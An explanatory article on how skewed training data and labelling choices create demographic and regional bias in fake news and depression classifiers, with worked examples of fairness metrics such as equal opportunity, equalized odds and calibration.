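# Demographic and cultural bias in text datasets for fake news and mental health classifiers

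## What these classifiers do and what bias means here

A fake news classifier is a program that sorts articles, posts or single claims into true and false, sometimes with grades in between. A mental health classifier uses what a person has written or said to estimate whether they have depression or another condition. Both learn from datasets of texts already labeled with an answer, and English speakers, Western countries and users of a few social media platforms dominate these datasets. Researchers use "bias" for both this imbalance in the data and the unequal results a classifier may give, although either can occur without the other.

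### The two tasks

Mental health classifiers mostly read social media posts or transcripts of clinical interviews. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 social media studies, most of them about depression, and found that 32 used Twitter. A typical study gathers posts by searching for words such as "depression", and its classifier gives a yes or no for each post or user. Interview studies have fewer participants but more text from each. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with 189 participants, with depression scores from a standard questionnaire, the PHQ-8. The classifiers in that study label each transcript "depressed" or "not depressed".

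Fake news detection has a vaguer target. Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer (2024), in *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages*, define fake news as fabricated information that copies the look of news without the organisation or intent behind real news, and treat it as one form of misinformation. They also found that papers from 2016 to 2023 used the two terms loosely, so a "fake news" dataset may also contain rumours and propaganda.

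Some fake news classifiers judge an article by its wording, its publisher or how it spreads, while others look for evidence. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) divides the work into three stages: finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence about them, and predicting a verdict. Recent systems can run all three with a large language model. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) built one, RealTiCheck, which searches the web for news about a claim and decides whether that evidence supports it. They then hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims less than a day old, and compared the verdicts.

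Platforms use such classifiers to decide what to check and what to show. Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes software, used in many countries outside the United States, that predicts which posts are likely to be misinformation, partly from comments expressing disbelief. Independent fact-checkers then rate the posts. This arrangement may not last, because Meta said in 2025 that it would replace the fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts, and in September 2026 it began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the company's oversight board objected that the notes often rely on fact-checking.

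Journalists also use these tools. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) describes a team in Abuja, Nigeria, that develops Dubawa AI, a fact-checking tool for West African media and the public. In mental health, OpenAI currently uses such tools. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains a feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, trained staff review the case and may send that contact a short notice.

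### Training, testing and prompting

Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, called the training set, using an algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels. The simplest models, such as "bag of words", record how often each word occurs and ignore the order, so "happy" and "not happy" differ only in the count for "not". Cao and colleagues found that 27 of the 47 studies they examined neither handled negation explicitly nor used a model that could account for it from context.

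Developers hold some examples back from training to learn whether the classifier works on new text. They use a validation set to choose settings and a test set for the final score. For small datasets, researchers can instead use cross-validation, in which they cut the data into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Cao and colleagues report that eight of the 47 studies did not divide their data adequately or did not explain how they had divided it. Without a proper split, a model may score well because it has memorised its examples. Even a proper test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so a test on English tweets does not measure errors on Swahili ones.

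Most classifiers now start from a model that has already learned general patterns of language. Developers fine-tune this model by training it further on the labelled examples. Junias and colleagues fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a language model already pre-trained on writing about mental health. The interviews were too long for the model, so they cut each one into overlapping windows of 300 words, had the model classify every window and took a majority vote. They kept all of a participant's windows in the same part of the data, so the model was never tested on anyone it had trained on.

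Prompting needs no task-specific training. The same researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's large language models, written instructions to act as an expert assistant and answer 1 for depressed or 0 for not depressed. The prompt also included one, three or five labelled interviews as examples, which makes this "few-shot" prompting; a prompt with no examples is "zero-shot". Such a classifier takes little time to set up, but skewed data can still be a problem because the model learned from text that its users can rarely inspect.

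### Reading the scores

A confusion matrix sorts a classifier's predictions by whether they were right. In an invented example, a classifier analyzes the posts of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not depressed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The usual scores all come from these cells:

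- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of depressed people whom the classifier flags: 70 / 100 = 0.70.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are depressed: 70 / 160 = 0.44.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without depression whom it wrongly flags: 90 / 900 = 0.10.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low: 2 × 0.44 × 0.70 / (0.44 + 0.70) = 0.54.
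- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-depressed people correctly left alone: (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 880 / 1,000 = 0.88. A program that flagged nobody would get 0.90. Accuracy therefore misleads when one category is rare, yet about a quarter of the studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed relied on it without correcting for the imbalance.

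Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of people who have the condition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 people in a million. A classifier with the recall and false positive rate of the example above would find 1,050 of them but also flag 99,850 other users, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Precision will therefore differ between two groups with different base rates, even if the classifier treats their texts identically.

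Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. RealTiCheck, whose positive category is "supported by the evidence", reached a precision of 0.88 when Arya and colleagues required 75% of the evidence to back a claim. Its best balance of precision and recall, an F1 of 0.83, came at 25%.

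All of these numbers measure agreement with the labels, and the labels can be wrong. In *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami point out that experts may disagree about whether an item is misleading, whereas almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog. RealTiCheck's F1 was 0.87 on the claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous.

### Skewed data and unequal performance

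Representation skew is a mismatch between the groups in a dataset and the groups on whom the classifier will be used. A performance gap is a difference in error rates or scores between two groups. The worry is that skew produces gaps, as it did in medicine with the Framingham Heart Study. The study began in 1948 with participants who were nearly all white, and doctors later applied its formula for heart disease risk widely. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) recount in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* that the formula predicted badly for non-white patients. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated their weights from racially diverse groups, the predictions became about equally good for everyone.

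But a classifier can perform unequally even when the data are nearly balanced. After exclusions, the gender analysis by Junias and colleagues covered 85 women and 101 men. Their fine-tuned model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72 for women and 0.66 for men, so it did better on the slightly smaller group. Recall differed by 0.14, but the data included only 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men, so that difference amounts to about three people, too few to draw firm conclusions about its size. The result does show that group size alone cannot predict which group a classifier will serve worse.

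Balancing the number of examples from each group may not reduce bias. The data may contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training set but is unrelated to it elsewhere, and the shortcut may work for only one group. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) gives another reason, which is that one group's examples may be harder to classify, so error rates would still differ between groups.

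A skewed training set can produce a classifier with no performance gap between groups, which is easiest to see when the classifier uses a single cue. Suppose it flags anyone who uses "I", "me" and "my" more often than some cut-off, because earlier studies associated these words with depression. Suppose also that depressed people in groups A and B have the same distribution of rates for these words, and that people without depression in the two groups do too. Then any cut-off gives both groups the same recall and false positive rate, even if the training set had 95 members of A for every 5 of B.

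Now suppose depressed members of B use fewer of these words. A cut-off learned mainly from A will miss more of them. Adding people from B to the training set lowers the cut-off, so the classifier finds more depressed members of B but also wrongly flags more people in both groups. This second case is realistic, as Junias and colleagues cite earlier work in which the link between first-person pronouns and depression depended on race.

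Borza and colleagues also found, in experiments on data that researchers collect site by site, as from hospitals, that more representative training sets frequently gave less fair classifiers. Over-sampling an under-represented group sometimes increased the bias against it, and sampling methods designed for fairness often selected extra people from the majority. Skewed data can still cause harm, but these results mean that someone has to measure the errors for each group, whatever the composition of the dataset.

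### Author, subject and place

A text can be linked to a group through its author, the people it describes, or the region and language it comes from. In depression data, people mostly talk about themselves, so the author and the subject are usually the same person. Gender gaps reported in depression detection almost always refer to the gender of the writer or speaker.

In fake news, the author, subject and reader may all be different people. A man in Lagos may write an article about a female minister for readers in Kano. Comparing error rates on articles by men and by women tests for bias by author, while replacing "she" with "he" throughout the article tests for bias by subject, whatever the author's gender. Research on hate speech has found problems of both kinds. Neumann and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers disproportionately marked tweets in African American English as toxic,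 which relates to how the author writes, and others in which they made similar errors on statements such as "I am gay", which relates to what the text mentions.

Region and language can cause bias in a different way, because they bring in names, political parties, institutions and idioms that may be missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues count seven high-resource languages, meaning those with heavy public and commercial investment: English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French, Arabic and Mandarin Chinese. They found that 83% of the work on misinformation detection from 2016 to 2023 dealt with one such language at a time. But language only partly indicates region. A Nigerian news site that publishes in English uses a high-resource language to report events that an American dataset does not cover.

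Neumann and colleagues also consider harm to the reader, whom they call the seeker of information. If a classifier misses false claims that circulate in an immigrant community, readers there bear the harm, regardless of who wrote the claims or whom they are about.

### What the errors cost

The harm from a wrong label depends on how people act on it. If a classifier misses a depressed person, that person gets no offer of help and loses the benefit of earlier treatment. Someone it wrongly flags may have to explain to a relative why a company sent a warning about self-harm. OpenAI has staff review each case before sending a notice, and concedes that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

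Staff who see only the conversations the software has flagged can stop false alarms but cannot catch the cases it misses. If recall is lower for one group, for instance because its members describe distress in different words, this kind of review does not correct the disparity.

With fake news, a wrong flag can keep readers from seeing a true report. Meta may show a post lower in people's feeds as soon as its software predicts misinformation, before any fact-checker has looked. The demotion is temporary, but a local outlet accurately reporting a flood or a vote count needs its readers that day. If fact-checkers repeatedly rate an account's posts false or altered, Meta stops recommending the account and can bar it from earning money or registering as a news page. These heavier penalties rest on human ratings, which can also be wrong if the fact-checkers are far from the events. Aïmeur and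 colleagues warn that wrong flags can suppress minority or dissenting views.

False news that the classifier misses misleads its readers and may keep influencing them even after a retraction. The harm is greater for some people than for others. Aïmeur and colleagues give the example of a model that detects political fake news well but consistently misses rarer false medical stories. Its overall score barely drops, but the people who most depend on accurate health information are left exposed to false stories. A missed false story about a minority also harms people who may never read it.

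Errors grow when one stage of a system feeds another. Neumann and colleagues observe that systems often define a claim as worth checking if it interests the general public, which excludes rumours aimed at a small community before any verdict is possible. Suppose the claim-picking stage catches 90% of the false claims that circulate in a majority group and 80% of those in a minority group, and the verdict stage then recognises 90% and 80% of the false claims that reach it. The whole system catches 81% of the false claims in the majority group and 64% of those in the minority group, so a 10-point gap at each stage becomes a 17-point gap overall.

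## How the datasets are collected and who is left out

A classifier can learn only from the texts its developers collected, and each step of collection leaves out some people or places. Developers build fake news and mental health datasets in the same four steps. They choose a source, such as Twitter or a fact-checking website, and filter its texts, for example by keyword or language. They then label the remaining texts and add a comparison group, which is real news or people without the mental health condition.

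### Depression data from social media

Twitter has been the most common source because researchers could download its public posts in bulk. In their assessment of sampling, Cao and colleagues report that 63.8% of the studies used Twitter, 23.5% used Reddit and 8.5% used Facebook, though elsewhere in the review they count 32 Twitter studies, which would be 68%. Using Twitter excludes people who are not on it or whose accounts are private, and it also skews the sample by gender. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reports that most users of X, as Twitter is now called, are men, while most users of Instagram and TikTok are women.

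About 80% of the studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed used non-probability samples, meaning that researchers took whoever was easy to find instead of giving every user a known chance of selection. They searched by keyword or reused existing datasets from sites such as Kaggle. Over 90% of the studies relied on English text. Only about a third stated where the users lived, so for most of the studies nobody can check which countries the training data came from. The review included only papers written in English, which probably makes English data look somewhat more dominant than they are. Still, *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026), which tested models on eight public datasets in various languages, also describes most available datasets as limited to one language and drawn mainly from Twitter, especially for languages with little digital text. One exception to the reliance on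 Twitter is a Russian collection of 34,000 posts from the social network VKontakte.

Researchers also need a way to find people with depression without examining them. In *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014) searched public tweets from 2008 to 2013 for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". They read the matches, removed jokes and quotations, and labelled the remaining users as having depression. This is a self-disclosure label, based on what people have publicly said about themselves. The method took little effort. The team found 441 people with depression after reading only half of the matching tweets, while an earlier project that recruited Twitter users through a questionnaire had found 117.

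The team then dropped anyone with fewer than 25 tweets and anyone whose tweets were less than 75% English, according to language-detection software.

| Group | Users at the start | Users kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | about 6,000 | 394 |
| Depression | about 5,000 (half of the matches read) | 441 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 477 | 244 |
| Seasonal affective disorder | 389 | 159 |
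| Random control users | 10,000 | 5,728 |

The two filters alone removed 43% of the randomly sampled control users, who did not need a diagnosis statement. The team did not report how many of these people the language rule removed, but that rule would exclude, for example, a bilingual person who writes half their posts in Spanish.

The following year, Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (2015), in *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task*, used the same method for a competition on depression and PTSD in which several teams tested their systems on the same data. They deleted each tweet that had revealed a diagnosis so that a classifier couldn't just look for that sentence, but some users mentioned their condition in other tweets too. The dataset has 477 users with depression, 396 with PTSD and one control user for each of them. Researchers have since reused it, for instance in *Gender and Racial Fairness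 in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021). The method is also still in use. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) analysed 792 people who had tweeted that they had a clinical diagnosis of ADHD or autism.

Datasets built from self-reported depression diagnoses leave out anyone who could not afford a clinician or never saw one. They also leave out people who do not announce their diagnosis publicly in words that match the search. For example, the search would miss someone who tweets about taking tablets for their nerves. In 2014 Coppersmith and colleagues conceded that they might have captured only people willing to speak openly about a very private matter. Fewer people will be willing where a diagnosis can lead to losing a job or a marriage. The team did not compare countries or cultures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

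Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 users on a platform, and 100 users in each are depressed. Twenty of the depressed users in A disclose a diagnosis, but only five in B do. If a dataset identifies depressed users by these disclosures, its depressed half will contain four members of A for each member of B, although depression is equally common in both groups. A random control group will contain about as many members of B as of A. A classifier trained on this data can therefore learn to treat writing typical of B as a sign that a user is not depressed, and miss more of B's depressed members.

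### Choosing people without the condition

Matching the control group to the depressed group keeps a classifier from relying on demographic differences between them, but only for the traits that researchers match on. For the 2015 competition, Coppersmith and colleagues used software that analyses language to estimate each user's age and gender, with female and male as the only gender options. They then paired each user who had a diagnosis with a control of the same estimated gender and the closest estimated age. A classifier trained on these pairs gains little by telling women from men. However, matching does not correct for people already missing from the data. If young women disclose most often, they will be overrepresented in both groups. The team did not match on race, country or dialect, and any errors in the age and gender estimates carried over into the matches.

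Other datasets have looser control groups. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) used one collection from Twitter and one from Reddit, both with randomly sampled controls. *Cost-sensitive Boosting Pruning Trees for depression detection on Twitter* (2019) describes a Twitter dataset from Tsinghua University that counts people as not depressed if they never tweeted the string "depress". This rule excludes people who write about someone else's depression, such as a nurse or a worried brother, from the control group, so a classifier can separate the two groups by topic alone. *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text* (2022) describes a dataset with this rule whose control tweets all come from December 2016, so a classifier could also do well on it by detecting talk of Christmas.

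Random controls inevitably include some depressed people who never said so. In 2015 Coppersmith and colleagues expected this and kept those people in their control group. They also warned that their even split between users with a diagnosis and controls did not reflect the general population, where false alarms would be 7 to 15 times as frequent as in their test.

A recent dataset makes it possible to study people who do not disclose a diagnosis. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, selected communities on the Chinese platform Weibo ("Super-Topics") devoted to particular disorders, and added the members' other public posts. They separated users who state a diagnosis from those who only take part in the discussion. They found that the differences between Weibo and Twitter often exceeded the differences between disorders. For a classifier trained to tell disorders apart on English tweets,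 moving to Weibo may therefore change the text more than a change of disorder would.

### Interviews, clinical notes and essays

Mental health datasets from outside social media generally do not depend on people disclosing their condition in public. Puspo and colleagues reviewed 45 such datasets, published between 2004 and 2025, which include interviews, hospital records, essays, forum posts and suicide notes. Many of the labels came from clinicians or standard questionnaires, but a few datasets, mostly from forums, relied on what users said about themselves.

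Of the 45 datasets, 62.2% are in English and 17.8% are in Chinese. A few others are in languages such as Korean, Polish, Greek, Japanese, Thai and Arabic, and none is in a low-resource language. The reviewers searched only in English and may have missed some work, but the language gap is too large for this to fully explain it. Depression appears in 33 of the datasets, anxiety in 12 and schizophrenia in five.

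Hospital records cover only people who reached the hospital, and many other datasets draw on one kind of participant, such as students, veterans, seafarers or new mothers. Some are also very small. For example, a Polish schizophrenia dataset has 94 interviews.

Access restrictions further limit which datasets researchers can use. Few of the English datasets that anyone may download deal with depression, and none comes from a clinic. English clinical datasets usually require a signed agreement or are closed to outsiders. Chinese datasets are more often public. Researchers who cannot get permission to use the English clinical data are likely to return to social media data.

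### Which claims get checked

Developers of fake news datasets mostly leave out claims and outlets, which also excludes the people who depend on them. In *Fake news detection*, D'Ulizia (2021) surveyed 27 public datasets from papers published up to 2019. Twenty-two were only in English, one only in Spanish and one only in Chinese, and three were multilingual. Over half covered politics, and at most two covered health.

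LIAR, a widely used dataset, contains 12,836 short English statements from 2007 to 2016, taken from the American fact-checking website PolitiFact. PolitiFact's journalists chose which statements to check and rated their accuracy, and most of the statements concerned American politics. A false rumour about a clinic in Nairobi, or one that circulated only in Spanish in Texas, had almost no chance of being included.

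LIAR has a better comparison group than many other datasets because its true statements come from the same website as its false ones, and often from the same kind of speaker. A classifier therefore cannot separate them by origin.

PolitiFact uses six grades of truth. One reason many developers reduce such scales to two, according to D'Ulizia, is that classifiers have exceeded 90% accuracy with two grades but stayed below 30% with six. The reduction hides disagreements about what "fake" means. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, converted the labels in ten English datasets to "real" and "fake" to compare them. They acknowledge that this erased differences in meaning, since datasets have their own rules for satire and partly false claims.

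### Labels for whole publishers

Checking articles one at a time is slow, so the largest datasets use publisher-level labels, which mark every article on a site as real or fake according to the site's reputation. NELA-GT is a series of English datasets labeled this way. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) report in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* that the 2019 edition has about 1.18 million articles from 261 sources, most of them rated reliable, mixed or unreliable. To get two clear classes, they discarded the mixed and unrated sources, which removed about half of the articles. The unrated sources are probably smaller and more local than the rest.

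Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms*, had to narrow the data much further. They started with the 713,000 articles of the 2018 edition. They took credibility labels from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites on nine criteria, and political leanings from ratings by the news outlet BuzzFeed. Only 102,000 articles came from sites with both labels. Of these, 39,650 are labeled right-leaning and fake, and 34,363 of those come from two sites, the Drudge Report, which mainly collects links to other sites' stories, and the blog Instapundit. About 61% of the articles from right-leaning sites are labeled fake, compared with 29% of those from left-leaning sites, so signs of a conservative outlook help to predict the fake label.

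A classifier trained on labels like these tends to learn to recognise the outlet. Every article from a site has the same label, so anything that identifies the site also predicts the label, such as its headline style, a regular columnist or a topic it often covers. If developers split the articles at random, each site appears in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier can use the same cues in the test and score highly. On a site that was not in the data, the style is unfamiliar and doesn't help the classifier judge whether an article is true. Developers can expose the problem by keeping all of a site's articles on one side of the split, much as Junias and colleagues did with each participant's interview windows.

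Publisher labels are also often wrong about individual articles. For *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (2023), Park, Mergerson and colleagues sampled 1,000 articles from the first ten days of February 2018, split equally by publisher label between left and right and between real and fake. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former fact-checker, then judged each article. They removed articles that were neutral, impossible to verify or not about US politics, which left 706, including 662 from sites with a left or right label. The students' judgments matched the publisher labels on political leaning for 95% of the 662 articles, but on credibility for only 51%.

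NewsGuard's rating made all 76 articles from Bipartisan Report, a left-leaning site, fake, but the students found only 12 that deserved the label. The right-leaning News Busters had a good rating, yet 32 of its 79 articles were fake by the students' judgement. The mismatch was larger on the left:

| Articles marked fake | By publisher | By article |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 210 | 78 |
| Right-leaning | 158 | 112 |

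(One table in the paper gives 194 for the last figure, apparently because it swaps the real and fake counts for right-leaning articles. The other tables imply 112.) A classifier trained on the publisher labels would learn to flag many accurate left-leaning stories. A fairness audit that used the same labels would count those flags as correct and miss the problem.

The students' labels are also open to dispute. They counted articles that mixed true and false claims as fake, and these made up 169 of the 190 fake articles. The other 21 were mostly false. Trained coders agreed less on credibility than on leaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for credibility and 0.91 for leaning. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

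Park and colleagues then trained a classifier on the article-level labels. It correctly classified 81.5% of the left-leaning articles and 65.9% of the right-leaning ones, which they interpreted as political bias. Most of this gap may exist because a larger share of the left-leaning articles were labeled true (317 of 395, compared with 199 of 311 on the right). A program that labeled every article true would score 80% on the left-leaning articles and 64% on the right-leaning ones. (The paper reports an overall score of 58.9% for such a program, but its counts imply 73%.) The result is therefore weak evidence that the classifier handles conservative articles less well.

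The same features and type of model had reached 87.85% with publisher labels, compared with 74.5% with article labels. This fits the idea that the earlier classifier was partly recognising outlets. But the article-level dataset was also far smaller, which would lower the score anyway.

### Where the real news comes from

The clearest failure in fake news datasets comes from the real news used for comparison. ISOT, a popular dataset, has 44,898 articles, mainly about politics and largely American. All of its real news comes from one agency, Reuters, while its fake news comes from many websites, so a classifier can solve the task by recognising Reuters articles.

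Kishi and colleagues tested how well such learning transfers to other datasets. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, separately on four datasets and tested each version on three of them. The four were ISOT, NELA-GT, a Kaggle competition dataset of about 26,000 articles, and FakeNewsNet, whose 18,018 articles are mostly about entertainment. The results are reported as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake news.

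| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The ISOT classifier was almost perfect on ISOT but failed on other datasets. On Kaggle its accuracy was 0.548 and its macro-F1 was 0.354, exactly what it would score by giving every article the same label. Kishi and colleagues concluded that it had mainly learned to tell sources apart.

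The NELA-GT classifier did best on data it had not seen, despite its crude labels. The proposed explanation is that the dataset covers so many outlets that no single house style dominates. Even so, the classifier's score fell from 0.787 on its own test set to 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which follows the same labelling policy but has different articles and about twice as many sources. LLaMA 3.1, a large language model given no training examples, did about as well as the NELA-GT classifier on Kaggle (0.667) and FakeNewsNet (0.604), but worse on ISOT (0.851).

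The outlets cannot explain all of these drops. Dell'Oglio and colleagues point out that datasets differ in topic, period, source and labelling rules all at once, so comparing whole datasets cannot separate these causes. A classifier trained on political articles would probably struggle with celebrity gossip even if its training labels were flawless. A reader in a country that the training data do not cover faces all of these differences at once.

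### Languages in fake news datasets

Multilingual datasets are the obvious remedy for the dominance of English. In *BLUFF*, Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues (2026) compare their own dataset with nine earlier ones that each cover at least five languages.

| Dataset | Languages | Items | Regions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsPolyML | 5 | 32,000 | 5 |
| TALLIP | 5 | not given | 5 |
| MM-COVID | 6 | 11,000 | 6 |
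| PHEME | 15 (disputed) | 6,000 | none |
| X-FACT | 25 | 31,000 | none |
| FbMultiLingMisinfo | 38 | 14,000 | none |
| MultiClaim | 39 | 31,000 | none |
| FakeCOVID | 40 | 8,000 | 105 |
| MuMiN | 41 | 13,000 | none |
| BLUFF | 78 | 201,000 | 12 |

The figure for PHEME is doubtful, since D'Ulizia lists it as English and German only. More importantly, a dataset can cover many languages but have little text in each. FakeCOVID averages about 200 items per language, and Lucas and colleagues note that the low-resource languages in the larger datasets often have fewer than 100 items each, sometimes fewer than ten. That is hardly enough to train a classifier or even measure its errors reliably.

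Of BLUFF's 78 languages, 58 are low-resource, far more than in any of the other datasets. Its human-written part, about 123,000 items from fact-checkers, covers 57 languages. The other 21 have only text that a language model wrote or helped to write, which fills a gap in the data but may not resemble the rumours that speakers of those languages share.

### What the datasets record about people

To compare error rates between groups, researchers need to know who belongs to which group. Of the 45 datasets that Puspo and colleagues reviewed, gender and age each appear in more than 24. Race, ethnicity and education appear less often, and income even less often.

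Social media users often do not state their age or gender, so researchers infer them. *Leveraging Linguistic Characteristics for Bipolar Disorder Recognition with Gender Differences* (2019) assigned gender by hand from account names, profiles and photos, and discarded anyone whose clues conflicted. This rule probably removes transgender and non-binary people more often than others. *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (2019) used what people stated in their profiles, which gave reference sets of 1,061 users for age and 1,464 for gender. Vulnerable users stated their age more often, so the users whose age is known are not a representative sample.

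Location is harder to recover. The organisers of CLPsych 2015 deleted geolocation data to protect users' privacy and kept only the time zone users had set in their profiles.

Fake news datasets contain even less information about people. ISOT gives neither the author nor the date of an article. LIAR includes each speaker's name, party and home state, but not their gender or age. Four of the nine earlier multilingual datasets in the BLUFF comparison report regions. D'Ulizia recorded eleven characteristics for each of the 27 datasets in the 2021 survey, including language, topic and size, but not the age, gender or region of anyone involved. None of the 27 dataset descriptions mentions the readers the false news targeted.

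## How unequal performance is measured

Researchers measure a performance gap by calculating the same score for each group and comparing the results. Different scores can give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier reads the posts of 1,000 women, 100 of whom are depressed, and 1,000 men, 50 of whom are depressed.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Depressed and missed | 20 | 20 |
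| Not depressed but flagged | 90 | 38 |
| Not depressed and not flagged | 810 | 912 |

### Scores for each group

Recall is 80 / 100 = 0.80 for women and 30 / 50 = 0.60 for men. The F1 score is twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the wrong flags and the misses. It is 160 / (160 + 90 + 20) = 0.59 for women and 60 / (60 + 38 + 20) = 0.51 for men. Overall recall is 110 / 150 = 0.73, which hides the weaker result for men because two-thirds of the depressed people are women.

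Accuracy gives the opposite impression, 94% for men and 89% for women, because depression is rarer among the men.

The worst-group score is the lowest score of any group, here a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.51. Its advantage over the gap is that it would not improve if a developer closed the recall gap by making the classifier miss more women.

### Parity conditions

Three common conditions each require some rate to be equal in both groups. In the formulas, P means "probability" and the bar means "given that".

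- Demographic parity: P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man).
- Equal opportunity: P(flagged | woman, depressed) = P(flagged | man, depressed). Recall is the same in both groups.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and P(flagged | woman, not depressed) = P(flagged | man, not depressed). Recall and the false positive rate are both the same.

The classifier in the example fails all of them:

| Rate | Women | Men | Gap |
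|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 17.0% | 6.8% | 10.2 points |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. Demographic parity permits careless decisions about one group as long as both groups are flagged at the same rate. In the example, a developer could reach it by flagging another 102 men at random, only about two of whom would be depressed. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the base rates differ, since flagging exactly the depressed people would mean flagging 10% of the women and 5% of the men.

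A classifier that flags everyone satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, because the rates these criteria compare are all 100% in every group. In the example, though, its precision would be 10% for women and 5% for men. A gap near zero therefore means little unless performance scores are reported with it. One of the models that Junias and colleagues adjusted for fairness came close to flagging everyone.

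The most suitable fairness condition depends on what a flag does. Hardt and colleagues intended equal opportunity for desirable outcomes, such as loans, where people who would repay should be equally likely to get one whatever their group. This suits a depression flag that leads to help. A fake news flag penalizes the publisher, so honest publishers need equal false positive rates across groups, which equal opportunity does not require when "fake" is the positive class.

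Papers also score these conditions differently, so similar numbers from two papers may not be comparable. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026), a study of gender bias in fake news detection, uses the larger of the recall gap and the false positive gap as its equalized odds score, which would be 0.20 in the example. Junias and colleagues subtract the recall gap from one, which would give 0.80, and call the result equalized odds although it leaves out false positives. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* describes equal opportunity as a condition on the false positive rate, whereas Hardt and colleagues define it by recall.

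### Calibration

Calibration concerns the scores that many classifiers produce before anyone applies a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define calibration within groups as requiring that a share v of the people in each group who score v are truly positive. For a depression classifier, this means P(depressed | score = v, woman) = P(depressed | score = v, man) = v. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that the share be the same in both groups.

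Suppose the classifier in the example gives a score of 0.45 to everyone it flags and 0.02 to everyone else. Among people who score 0.45, 47% of the women and 44% of the men are depressed. Among those who score 0.02, 2.4% of the women and 2.1% of the men are depressed. The scores are therefore almost calibrated for both sexes, and a counsellor has little reason to take a flagged man less seriously than a flagged woman. Yet the classifier misses 40% of depressed men and only 20% of depressed women.

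### When base rates differ

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is usually unavoidable. A calibrated score can have the same average in both groups among truly positive people, and also among truly negative people, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The same limit applies to approximate versions of these conditions. In the example, depressed women get an average score of 0.36 and depressed men 0.28.

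For yes-or-no flags, the conflict follows from one equation. Let p be the base rate in a group, TPR the recall, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the precision. The classifier correctly flags a share p × TPR of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − p) × FPR. Putting these shares into the formula for precision and rearranging it gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

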